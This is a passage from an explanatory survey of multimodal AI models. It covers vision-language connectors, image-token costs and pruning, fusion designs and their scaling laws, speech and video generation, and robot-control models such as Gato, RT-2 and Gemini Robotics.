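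Six months later, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, used a version of CLIP that takes 336-pixel images, and added ordinary question-answering data. The larger version scored 80.0% on VQAv2, but it had trained on that benchmark's images, while Flamingo's prompts had contained only 32 of them. LLaVA-1.5 was also evidence against freezing the language model at every stage. A rival, InstructBLIP, had trained only its connector and tended to give one-word answers even when asked for detail, which Liu and colleagues blamed partly on the frozen language model. Flamingo's losses came from long training on web data. LLaVA's second stage may have done less harm because it was short and its answers were well written.

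### What a picture costs

LLaVA-1.5's encoder cuts a 336-pixel square image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 336 / 14 = 24 patches along each side. Each patch becomes one token, so the image takes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens, roughly as many as a page of text. GPT-3's 2,048-token prompt could have held three such images. Doubling the side to 672 pixels gives 48 × 48 = 2,304 tokens, so the computation needed grows quickly with resolution.

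Video needs far more tokens. One minute at one frame a second and 576 tokens a frame comes to 34,560 tokens. That is 60 times as many as for one picture, but attention takes about 3,600 times as much arithmetic because it compares tokens in pairs. In *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2025) calculated that a 90-minute film at 10 frames a second and 1,000 tokens a frame comes to 54 million tokens.

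Sound takes comparatively few tokens. Software first converts the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each pitch in each short slice of time, and an audio encoder turns the chart into vectors. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and several universities, describes how the open model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni handles speech. Like LLaVA-1.5, it uses an encoder and a two-layer connector, but the encoder processes sound instead of images. The encoder merges every eight slices into one, so with the usual 10-millisecond slices, a minute of sound would take 750 tokens.

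### Making the sequence shorter

Neighbouring patches of a blue sky hold almost the same information, as do neighbouring frames of a video, so developers looked for ways to use fewer tokens. The simplest is to average each block of four patches, which turns 576 tokens into 144. A variant called pixel unshuffle joins the four vectors end to end, and the connector then compresses them, so less information is lost at the start. Other methods merge tokens with similar vectors wherever they are in the picture, though Shao and colleagues warn that this can make the positions of things less precise. Learned queries like Flamingo's give a fixed number of tokens, however large the input is. Flamingo used 64 tokens for a 22-second clip, which was about the average length in its training data. At one frame a second and LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens a frame, the same clip would take 12,672 tokens.

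Pruning discards tokens. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) gave a reason to think this was safe. In the deeper layers of the model it examined, a system prompt token (part of the developer's standing instructions) received on average 472 times as much attention as an image token. A program could therefore drop half the image tokens after the second layer with little loss.

There is a limit, however. Shao and colleagues collected results for LLaVA-1.5 with a pruning method called VisPruner:

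| Image tokens kept | VQAv2 (general questions) | TextVQA (text in photographs) | POPE (is this object present?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 78.5 | 58.2 | 85.9 |
| 128 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 84.6 |
| 32 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 72.7 |

Removing more than three quarters of the tokens does little harm to the model's performance, but with only 32 left, the model makes many more mistakes about which objects are in the picture.

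Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Much Can We Prune?* whether such losses are unavoidable. For each image, they spent about half an hour on a top-end chip searching for the set of tokens that best supported answers to many different questions. With 20% of the tokens kept, the search preserved 96% of the full model's performance on a small test set, compared with 83% for the best existing method. Some of the questions used in the search overlapped with the test questions, but the search still preserved 91% without the overlapping ones, so much of the damage comes from choosing the wrong tokens. The search is far too slow for everyday use, but it gives developers of faster methods a target.

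The open models of 2025 and 2026 have built-in compression of visual input. An and colleagues report that InternVL-3.5 uses 256 tokens for detailed regions and 64 for plain backgrounds, which halves the total number of tokens, and that Kimi K2.5 averages consecutive video frames. Gemma 4 31B lets the user set the token budget, which can be high for reading small print and low for recognising an object.

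### GPT-4 with vision

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave examples of what the model could do with images. Asked what was unusual about a photograph, the model answered that a man was ironing clothes on a board attached to the roof of a moving taxi. It also summarised a research paper from images of its pages and explained one of the figures. Most people had to wait for the feature until 25 September, when OpenAI published its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which called it the latest capability that the company was "making broadly available". *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023) tested the model at length and found that it coped with images across a wide range of uses. The paper named mixed text-and-image output, video and audio as natural next steps.

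OpenAI didn't publish the architecture, so outsiders could only test the model's behaviour. *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) gave the model the exam without the images, with them, and with written captions in their place. On the 2023 mathematics exam, it scored 54.55%, 65.91% and 75.00% respectively. The higher score with captions suggests that the model's perception was weaker than its reasoning. The percentages fit an exam of 44 questions, though, so the gap between images and captions was only four questions, and there was no gap on the 2022 exam.

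### Where the design failed

Vision-language models were weak at counting and spatial relations from the beginning. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP did poorly at counting objects in simple computer-drawn scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car. This is probably because CLIP was trained to match each image with its caption among 32,768. Detecting kettles is usually enough to match a photograph of four kettles, and few captions mention how many there are or which one is on the left. LLaVA used CLIP's image encoder and kept it frozen, so its language model never received the details the encoder left out.

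Models could also miss how objects in an image were related. Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA a picture of a fridge that contained yogurt and, separately, strawberries. It said yes when asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt. They compared this to treating the image as a "bag of patches", with no information about how the parts belong together.

A language model's knowledge of what people usually write is useful, but it can also cause errors when the model relies on it instead of the image. Suppose 90% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow and the rest green. A model that guesses from those frequencies alone has an average error of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. If cars come equally often in five colours, the same approach gives an average error of ln 5, or about 1.61. Training therefore rewards using the image about five times as strongly for cars as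 for bananas, and the model is likely to call a green banana yellow. Alayrac and colleagues suspected that this kind of reliance on language patterns caused some of Flamingo's groundless guesses.

The same habits make benchmarks unreliable as tests of perception. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, text-only GPT-4 correctly answered 71% of the questions that came with an image, without seeing the images. On the Brazilian mathematics papers, the figure was over half. A high score on such a test may come in large part from questions that can be answered without the picture.

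### Which failures remain

Better training data quickly fixed part of the problem. The first LLaVA tended to answer yes to any yes-or-no question because its training examples contained few short answers. It scored 70.1 on the hardest version of POPE, where a program that always said yes would score about 67. LLaVA-1.5, trained on more suitable data, scored 84.2. Higher resolution also helped with small details, and many newer models cut a large image into tiles and encode each one separately.

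Lost detail was still a problem in 2026. Cho and colleagues found that existing pruning methods fell furthest behind their own search method on documents, charts, infographics and diagrams, where one misplaced token may hold the number needed for the answer. An and colleagues list distorted shapes and missing detail in unusually wide or tall images among the problems designers were working on. They add that models that handle time poorly can misreport when events in a video happen or confuse objects between frames. Developers have responded by giving tokens explicit coordinates in space and time.

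Text habits and invented content have not disappeared either. An and colleagues describe two models from April 2026, GLM-5V-Turbo and MiMo-V2.5, that separate perception from the reasoning that follows, partly to reduce hallucination. This suggests that their makers still considered hallucination a problem, but it doesn't show how often it happens. It is harder to tell how well models now count and judge spatial relations. The main results of Cho and colleagues are averages over nine benchmarks, which mix such questions with chart reading and general knowledge, so a model can improve on the average while still miscounting objects.

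### Why language came first

People learn to see before they learn to talk, but AI developers taught their models language before vision, partly because of the data available. The web holds trillions of words in which people explain, argue and work through problems. Image captions are short and shallow by comparison. The 400 million captions used to train CLIP contained about as many words in total as GPT-2's training text.

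Text also carries instructions. Earlier image systems usually had one fixed task each, such as labelling or outlining objects, whereas a language model accepts any task a user can put into words. By 2022 these models could follow examples and reason to some extent, so an image encoder only had to supply information about the image. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 125 multimodal models and found that most kept the language model frozen or tuned it lightly, to preserve its knowledge and save money.

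Reusing existing networks saved a great deal of computing. Training LLaVA-1.5 took about 26 hours on eight chips, or about 208 chip-hours. OpenAI had spent 12 days on 256 older, slower chips training the image encoder, or about 74,000 chip-hours, and the language model had cost its makers far more than LLaVA-1.5's training did. A university group could not have paid for all that, but it could download both networks and train the link between them.

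Joining pretrained parts is inexpensive, but An and colleagues at Tencent argue that it limits how deeply the modalities can interact, and they favour training on all of them jointly. Even so, in their May 2026 survey of leading open models, they found that separate vision encoders remained "the dominant paradigm" for understanding images, in Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 among others. The fusion labels used in surveys are a poor guide to how these models work. An and colleagues class many of them as "mid-fusion", and LLaVA is classed as "early fusion" in the 2025 survey of 125 models, but all of them pass an image through a separate encoder before the main network receives it.

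## Training one model on several kinds of data, and generating them

Flamingo and LLaVA can describe pictures but can't produce them, because they output only text. To make a transformer do both, developers have mostly either turned pictures into tokens that it can predict like words, or trained the same network on pictures with a second training method. Both approaches usually involve training on text and images together, which raises the question of whether a model gains anything from learning several kinds of data at once.

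### Pictures as tokens

*Chameleon* (2024), by a team at Meta, describes a model that treats pictures almost exactly like text. A separate network, the image tokenizer, divides a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 cells and computes a vector for each cell. It then replaces each vector with the number of the nearest entry in the codebook, a fixed list of 8,192 vectors. A decoder can turn the resulting sequence of 1,024 numbers back into an approximate picture.

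Meta added the 8,192 codes to the model's vocabulary and changed little else in the transformer. If a web page has the sentence "The red kettle is boiling" followed by a photograph, the model predicts the words, then a marker that opens a picture, then 1,024 codes in order. The error at each step is −ln p, as for text. To generate an image, the model picks codes one at a time and passes them to the decoder. This design is called early fusion, in which one network processes all modalities together from its first layer.

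The tokenizer discards a lot of the image. It reduces each cell of 16 by 16 pixels from 6,144 bits (768 brightness values of 8 bits each) to one of 8,192 codes, which takes only 13 bits. The loss is worst for small print, and the Chameleon team said the tokenizer's main weakness was pictures with a lot of text. The transformer can't recover what the tokenizer dropped, just as LLaVA's language model couldn't recover details that CLIP had left out.

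Training was also unstable. Chameleon converts the scores for words and image codes into probabilities in a single step, so the two compete for probability. An and colleagues at Tencent explain that this competition can make the numbers inside the network grow until training breaks down. Meta addressed this partly by rescaling the queries and keys to a standard size before multiplying them. Human judges rated the finished 34-billion-parameter model about level with GPT-4V on prompts that called for both text and pictures. Meta had added pictures from a separate generator to GPT-4V's answers. Meta released Chameleon's weights in June 2024 with image output disabled.

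The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence took the method much further in *Emu3.5* (2025). It trained a 34-billion-parameter model on over 10 trillion tokens, mainly video frames interleaved with transcripts of the speech in them. Predicting the next frame and sentence in a cooking video, for example, requires some knowledge of what happens after the cook adds the onions.

Emu3.5 took minutes to generate a picture because it produced thousands of image tokens one after another. The academy therefore adapted the trained model to predict a picture's tokens in parallel. An and colleagues report that this made single pictures about 20 times faster to generate without making them worse.

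### Predicting words and removing noise

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Well-known image generators such as Stable Diffusion already worked this way. In *Transfusion* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues, also mostly at Meta, trained one transformer to do both jobs:

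L = L_text + λ × L_image

L_text is the usual average of −ln p over the text tokens. L_image is the average of (ε − ε̂)², where ε is the noise the program added and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it. The weight λ, which Zhou and colleagues set to 5, determines how much the image loss counts relative to the text loss.

Suppose one of the numbers that represent the kettle photograph is 0.80, and the program draws a noise value of −0.50. It mixes them with weights whose squares add up to 1, such as 0.8 and 0.6:

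0.8 × 0.80 + 0.6 × (−0.50) = 0.34

The transformer receives 0.34, along with the caption and the rest of the noisy picture. If it estimates the noise as −0.30, the squared error is 0.04. If the average is also 0.04 over the whole picture, and the text has an average error of 1.61, then L = 1.61 + 5 × 0.04 = 1.81. Training adjusts one set of parameters to lower the sum. (In practice, a separate network compresses the picture first, and the program adds the noise to the compressed version.)

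Attention also works a little differently for pictures, whose patches can all draw on one another because a picture has no reading order. A word can draw only on earlier positions, since otherwise the model could copy the next word instead of predicting it.

Zhou and colleagues compared Transfusion with the Chameleon method on the same data, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. Transfusion needed about 3% of Chameleon's compute to match its image quality and about 22% to match its captions. It needed 50 to 60% to predict text equally well, even though both methods train on text in the same way. Zhou and colleagues traced part of this last gap to the changes that had kept Chameleon stable.

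Developers have continued to use discrete tokens despite this apparently decisive result. An and colleagues list 15 openly documented models that both understand and generate more than one modality, and mark nine as using discrete tokens. Three of the nine, SenseNova-U1, LongCat-Next and LLaDA2.0-Uni, date from April 2026. One attraction is simplicity, since a single training objective covers all the data. Better tokenizers also lose less information. LongCat-Next adjusts its codebook along with the rest of the model, so the codes can adapt to what the model needs.

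### Early against late fusion

Chameleon and Transfusion differ from LLaVA in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether a separate image encoder is worth having. Shukor, Fini and colleagues at Apple and Sorbonne University tested this directly in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), training 457 models that take in text and images and produce text.

They trained every model in the main comparison from scratch on all the data at once. In the early-fusion models, a single layer of multiplications converts image patches into vectors, which go straight into the transformer. The late-fusion models first pass the patches through an encoder like CLIP's. The models had 300 million to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 250 million to 400 billion tokens. The standard mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% documents with images among the text, and 10% plain text. Each image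 was 224 by 224 pixels, divided into 256 patches.

The researchers then fitted the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for text. Its two exponents are α and β, and C in the table is training compute.

| | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| α (effect of model size) | 0.301 | 0.290 |
| β (effect of data) | 0.335 | 0.338 |
| Best model size grows as | C^0.526 | C^0.538 |
| Best amount of data grows as | C^0.473 | C^0.462 |
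| Error falls as | C^−0.049 | C^−0.049 |

(The paper prints 0.636 where this table has 0.538. The lower figure follows from β / (α + β), and it agrees with the ratio of parameters to tokens in the paper's text.)

Both designs therefore improve at the same rate. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.049, or about 0.89. The exponent for GPT-3, which learned only from text, was −0.048. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should make an early-fusion model about 11 times larger and train it on about 9 times as many tokens. This is close to the equal growth in model size and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for text.

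The two designs performed about equally well with the same compute. Early fusion was slightly ahead at low compute, but its lead shrank as the models grew. It also trained faster, used less memory and needed fewer parameters. After fine-tuning on LLaVA's data, 1.5-billion-parameter versions averaged 47.6% with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion on five sets of questions about images. Early fusion was about two points ahead on reading text in photographs, and the two were level on general questions.

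The formula also predicted the error of an 8-billion-parameter model to within about 0.6%, which is reassuring, though frontier models are far larger. The small images are a more serious limitation. High-resolution documents need many more tokens, and developers have more well-tested ways to compress an encoder's output than to reduce the number of tokens in early fusion. The encoders in the late-fusion models were also trained from scratch, whereas developers can usually download a good one.

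### Two uses of "native"

An and colleagues call early fusion "the optimal pinnacle of native synergy" and expect designs with separate parts to converge on it. They argue mainly from architecture, saying that a separate encoder filters an image before the language model receives it, whereas a single network can learn for itself what to keep. That is plausible, but Shukor and colleagues gave both designs the same budget and found no such advantage in understanding images, apart from the small one at low compute. Neither paper settles whether early fusion is better for generating images, because the models Shukor and colleagues trained produced only text.

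The two papers also define "native" differently. Shukor and colleagues call a model native if its developers trained it from scratch on all modalities together, whether or not it has an encoder. An and colleagues define the word by architecture. They exclude late fusion but include "mid-fusion" models, in which encoders feed image information into a joint network. One of their examples is CogVLM, a 2023 model that is native only by their definition, because its developers added image-processing parts to a finished language model. A claim that native models are better, or that most new models are native, therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition applies. Ma, Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Large Language Models*, complain more generally that the field lacks a cohesive framework.

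An and colleagues also sort models by their output, which is more useful for tracking progress. They distinguish models that take in several modalities and answer in text, models that mainly generate a particular kind of output, such as video or speech, and models that both understand and generate several modalities. None of the 15 models in the last category produces all of text, images, audio and video. These models are also fairly small. The largest has 68.5 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5, which answers only in text, has a trillion.

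### The order in which BAGEL learned

The Chinese company ByteDance built BAGEL to understand, generate and edit images. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), Deng, Zhu and colleagues measured when each ability appeared during training by recording how many tokens the model had processed when it reached 85% of its best score on that ability.

| Ability | Training tokens |
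|---|---|
| Understanding images | 0.18 trillion |
| Generating images from text | 0.68 trillion |
| Ordinary editing | 2.64 trillion |
| Editing that requires reasoning | 3.61 trillion |

An ordinary edit might turn a red kettle blue. An edit that requires reasoning might show the kettle after an hour on a hot stove, so the model must infer that the water boils away and the metal discolours. Scores on edits that require reasoning were low for most of training, then roughly tripled late on.

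The order makes sense, because an edit requires the model to understand one picture and generate another. But understanding came first partly because of how ByteDance built the model. BAGEL started with an existing language model and image encoder that already worked well, and had to learn generation almost from scratch. ByteDance also raised the image resolution and the share of mixed text-and-image data after about 2.5 trillion tokens, just before ordinary editing reached its threshold. A different schedule might have changed the numbers, and perhaps the order of the later abilities.

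Another experiment gives better evidence that understanding supports editing. BAGEL processes an input picture with both an encoder suited to meaning and a compressor suited to pixel detail. When Deng and colleagues removed the encoder's tokens, ordinary editing barely got worse, but the score for edits that require reasoning fell by 16%.

### Speech without a transcript

Until 2024, spoken conversation with a language model usually relied on a chain of three programs. One transcribed the user's speech, the language model wrote a reply, and a third program read the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gave the average delay in ChatGPT's chain as 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The chain also lost everything that a transcript leaves out, such as the tone of voice that shows whether "Oh, great" is sincere or sarcastic.

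OpenAI trained GPT-4o as one network for text, images and audio. It answered speech after 0.32 seconds on average, and after 0.23 seconds at best. (People usually leave about 0.2 seconds between turns in conversation.)

OpenAI didn't explain how GPT-4o represents sound, but the French laboratory Kyutai explained the design of Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model from September 2024. Moshi's audio tokenizer cuts sound into 12.5 slices a second. For each slice, it picks the nearest entry in one codebook, then uses a second codebook to encode the remaining difference, and so on through eight codebooks. Each second of speech therefore takes 100 codes, compared with three or four tokens for a transcript. Kyutai trained the tokenizer so that the early codes carry mostly the meaning of the words and the later ones add the details of the voice.

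Moshi processes the user's voice and its own as two parallel streams, so it can listen while it talks, and it responds in about 0.2 seconds. A direct speech model may still rely on text, and Moshi predicts the text of its speech slightly before the sound because Kyutai found that this improved the quality of its language.

A model that reasons carefully is slower to reply, and ten seconds of reasoning before an answer is a long delay however the model handles sound. An and colleagues describe a common solution, in which a large network reasons while a small one produces the speech. Qwen3-Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba, works this way.

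Li and Crew introduced the conversational model Gemini 4 Live in December 2026. It starts speaking after 0.39 seconds in Google's tests, according to Levytam's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* (2026). Its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live, took over a second, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026).

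| System | Date | Typical delay before speaking |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT voice chain with GPT-4 | 2023 | 5.4 s |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.32 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | September 2026 | over 1 s |
| Gemini 4 Live | December 2026 | 0.39 s |

The companies may measure delay from different starting points, so small differences between their figures mean little. Even so, most of the gain in speed came when direct models replaced the chain, and delays in late 2026 were no shorter than the one OpenAI reported in 2024. Since then, the companies seem to have improved what a model can do within the same short delay. Gemini 4 Live also lets developers adjust the level of reasoning to get quicker or more considered answers.

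### Video models as general learners

GPT-3 learned to do many language tasks by predicting text. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether models that generate video similarly learn to do many visual tasks. Their paper, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), tests Veo 3, a Google model that turns a prompt and a starting image into a short video.

To have Veo 3 solve a maze, the researchers gave it a picture of the maze as the first frame and told it to move the marker to the goal without crossing walls. They then checked whether the marker followed a legal path in the resulting video. For edge detection, a classic task in computer vision, they told it to turn the picture gradually into an outline drawing. They generated 18,384 videos for 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they scored.

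Veo 3 managed many of these tasks without being trained specifically for them. Given ten attempts, it solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. On edge detection it scored 0.77, below the 0.90 of the best specialised system. It did worse than chance on visual analogies involving reflection or rotation. Wiedemer and colleagues compare the video frames to the written steps of chain-of-thought prompting, since each frame of a maze video is a small move toward the answer.

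The comparison between Veo 3 and GPT-3 is based on both being large generative models that were trained on enormous amounts of web data and can do new tasks from an instruction. Like Veo 3, GPT-3 was behind specialised systems on many tests when it appeared, but general language models later replaced most of those systems. The jump from Veo 2 to Veo 3 in about half a year suggests that video models could follow the same path.

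The evidence is thinner than it was for GPT-3, though. OpenAI tested eight models and published their sizes, so readers could see scores rise with scale. Google hasn't published the size of either Veo model, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Veo also receives prompts that a language model has rewritten, and that language model might do some of the reasoning. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this by giving several of the tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't reliably solve them from the image alone, so the rewriter probably doesn't explain the main results.

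Cost is a more practical obstacle. At the prices in TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, ten seconds of 720p video from Google's newer Omni model costs about $0.70, so ten attempts at a maze would cost about $7. A conventional program can solve the maze for almost nothing. Generated videos also don't always obey physics, and a model that gets solid objects wrong is unreliable for reasoning about them. An and colleagues describe objects that float, melt or pass through one another, and Google DeepMind lists complex motion among the known limitations of the first Omni model.

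### Whether the modalities help one another

Much of the disagreement about "transfer" between modalities comes from mixing up two comparisons. In the first, a developer adds a trillion image tokens to a trillion text tokens and checks whether the model gets better at text. In the second, the developer can train on only a trillion tokens in total and must remove text to make room for images, so the model may get worse at text even if it learns something from the images.

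Training on text clearly helps a model work with images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Han, Tong and colleagues ran over 100 controlled experiments in which they varied the text used to pretrain a language model, then gave the model images. Pretraining on more code, mathematics and academic writing kept improving visual reasoning. Text that describes how things look was also necessary, but a fairly small amount gave most of the benefit. This helps explain why late fusion needed so little extra training.

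Shukor and colleagues measured how long that head start lasts by comparing early-fusion models trained from scratch with models that began as a language model already trained on over 2 trillion text tokens. On image captions, the models trained from scratch caught up after fewer than 100 billion tokens. On data with more language in it, such as plain text and documents with images, they might need up to a trillion.

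It is harder to show that images help with text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), by Tong, Fan and colleagues, comes closest to a fair test because the researchers used the Transfusion method to train their models from scratch on text, images and video, with no earlier pretraining on text. They found that visual and language data complemented each other and improved performance on later tasks. They also found that vision needs far more data than language as models grow, so the best mixture for a small model may be wrong for a large one. These results cover multimodal abilities as well as text, and they don't show that training a frontier model on a billion videos would make it better at a text task such as writing contracts.

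Understanding and generating images can also interfere with each other when one model does both. An and colleagues point out that understanding an image requires the model to discard detail, while drawing one requires it to keep detail, so the two tasks place conflicting demands on a shared representation. Janus-Pro uses a separate image encoder for each task. BAGEL goes further, using separate sets of parameters for understanding and generation that share the same attention.

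A network can also learn which parts to share between text and images. Shukor and colleagues built versions of their early-fusion models with eight alternative sub-networks, called experts, in each layer, and trained the models to choose which expert should process each token. These models had lower errors than ordinary ones that used the same number of parameters per token. They also did better than models in which one expert was assigned to text and another to images in advance. Many experts specialised in text or in images, mostly in the earliest and last layers, while the middle layers shared more. This suggests that text and images need different processing near the input and output but have something in common in between.

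The studies support combining modalities for tasks that involve more than one. They give no strong reason to expect large gains on text-only tasks from images or video, which may be one reason the leading general models of 2026 still answer in text.

### How far Gemini Omni is one model

Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presented the Omni line in May 2026 as a model that can create anything from any input, "starting with video", and promised image and audio output later. Progress since then has been mostly in video. In August, Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* listed text and video as outputs and images as input only. In November, Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced 15-second clips, better consistency and a 30% lower price. According to TrustList, that version outputs text and video with sound. As of November, Omni was therefore closer to accepting any input than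 to creating any output.

Google also still has separate models for images and speech. Its general model Gemini 3.8 Flash outputs only text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, 2026).

It is harder to say whether Omni itself is one network. The architecture section of Google DeepMind's May model card is a single sentence describing the model as a transformer with native support for text, vision, video and audio *inputs*. It doesn't explain how the model makes video. According to the card's description, Omni "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models", which could mean that Google trained one network on everything, or that a Gemini model interprets the request and passes instructions to a video generator.

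Open models show that both arrangements are practical. Transfusion uses one transformer for everything. In Mamoda2.5, a language network produces a compact plan and a separate diffusion network draws the picture. An and colleagues also count Mamoda2.5 among the models that both understand and generate. Kling-Omni, a Chinese video model, pairs a component that rewrites and enriches the prompt with a diffusion generator. A user who types a request and gets a video back can't easily tell which design produced it.

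Google's per-token pricing also doesn't show whether Omni predicts discrete tokens the way Chameleon does. Google bills 720p video at 5,792 tokens per second, so a 15-second clip would come to 86,880 tokens, but TrustList gives the output limit as 65,536. The billed tokens are therefore probably just an accounting measure.

Google has not published Omni's size, how many networks it contains, whether it uses diffusion, or whether it shares parameters with the Gemini models that write text. OpenAI disclosed slightly more about GPT-4o. It said that one network processed all inputs and outputs, and later that its image generation was autoregressive (it predicts an image piece by piece), but it did not disclose the model's size or tokenizer. Omni might therefore count as a hit or a miss for anyone who forecast a single model for all modalities, depending on facts that only Google has.

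## From answering questions to reasoning over images and acting

Meta's Chameleon could produce pictures because its vocabulary included codes for parts of a picture. Developers can add actions in the same way, using tokens that stand for button presses or motor commands. A transformer can learn to predict these tokens as it predicts words, and a program can carry out the predicted actions on a games console or a robot arm.

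### Gato: one sequence for everything

DeepMind built a model of this kind two years before Chameleon. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that captioned photographs, played video games and moved a robot arm, all with the same weights.

Gato represented text as tokens numbered from 0 to 31,999, and button presses as whole numbers. For a continuous quantity, such as the torque (turning force) at a robot's joint, the program scaled the value to lie between −1 and 1, found which of 1,024 equal bins it fell into, and added 32,000 to the bin's number. A scaled torque of 0.25, for example, falls into bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. Gato could take in images, as patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but could not produce them.

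To control a robot, Gato received the camera image and joint readings, then predicted action tokens one at a time. A program converted the tokens into a movement. After the robot moved, the new image and readings were added to the end of its input sequence.

Gato learned by imitation. DeepMind had specialist programs that had each learned a single task by trial and reward, and Reed and colleagues trained Gato mostly to predict what those programs had done. About 85% of the training mixture came from games, simulated robots and similar tasks, and the rest was text and pictures with text. (The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had predicted in 2021 that agents would come from training on games.)

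Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of 604 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's score. It matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. It stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm about as well as a program trained only for stacking. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong.

Training on one task did little to improve performance on the others. A model of the same size trained only on Atari reached the human average in 44 games, almost twice as many as Gato. Reed and colleagues also kept four tasks out of the training data, pretrained smaller versions of Gato on different data mixtures, and fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of those four tasks.

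| Missing task | Pretraining on everything else | Pretraining on text and pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Best result, by a small margin | Did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than pretraining on similar 3D tasks | Helped |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

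Gato did better when the new task was close to the old ones. Its training data included the arm stacking red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue blocks on green ones, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. Still, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) judged that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework".

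Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and had trained it from random parameters. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) identifies the cost of training from scratch as the bottleneck for general agents, and describes a shift to building on existing multimodal models. One example is the agent in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), which covers robots, games and screens, much as Gato did, but starts from a pretrained multimodal model. It picked up objects in unfamiliar simulated scenes 83% of the time.

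### RT-2: robot movements as text

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) had already taken this approach with real robots in *RT-2*. They started with Google models of up to 55 billion parameters that could answer questions about pictures, then trained them further on a mixture of web data and recordings collected from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen.

The model answered an instruction with a string of eight numbers, such as 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. The first number controls whether the task ends, the next three move the robot's gripper through space, the next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes it. Each number after the first identifies one of 256 bins. If the gripper could move up to 5 cm either way in one step, each bin would cover about 0.4 mm, and a move of 3 cm in the positive direction would be bin 204. Brohan and colleagues used number tokens already in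 the vocabulary or reassigned its rarest tokens, so the network needed no new parts.

They compared RT-2 with RT-1, which had learned from the same robot recordings without the web pretraining. These are the success rates of the largest RT-2, in per cent:

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 92 | 91 |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places | 32 | 62 |
| New kinds of instruction | 17 | 60 |

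The new instructions included moving a can to a picture of Taylor Swift and moving a banana near the sum of two plus one. RT-1's small size, only 35 million parameters, could explain part of the gap, but most of the benefit came from what RT-2 had already learned. A 5-billion-parameter RT-2 scored 42% in unfamiliar conditions with the pretraining and 9% without it. Text and pictures probably helped RT-2 more than Gato because RT-2's tests required knowledge that the web contains, such as who Taylor Swift is. That kind of knowledge doesn't help with tasks like balancing a pole, which Gato was trained to do.

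RT-2 learned no new movements from the web. It could not fold a towel or wipe a table with one, because the robot recordings had no examples of either. It was also slow. The largest version, which ran in a data centre, produced only one to three commands a second.

Brohan and colleagues briefly trained one version of their model to write a plan before producing the numbers for a movement. Given "Bring me a drink", it wrote that it would pick up a can of 7up, then produced the numbers to do so.

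### Gemini Robotics: a planner and a pair of hands

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with the speed problem. A model derived from Gemini 2.0 ran in a data centre, and a small decoder on the robot's computer turned its output into movements. The delay from camera picture to movement was about a quarter of a second, but the system produced several actions at a time, so the robot could still carry out 50 a second.

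People had operated robots remotely for thousands of hours to supply the training data. On half of 20 short tasks, the model succeeded more than 80% of the time without further training, though threading a shoelace was still very hard. Google DeepMind then fine-tuned it for six longer tasks, using 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each, and the average success rate was 79%. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials of packing a lunch box, which took over two minutes. The same network trained only on the demonstrations of these six tasks never succeeded at any of them, so broad training on other robot tasks, which had given Gato mixed results, was necessary here.

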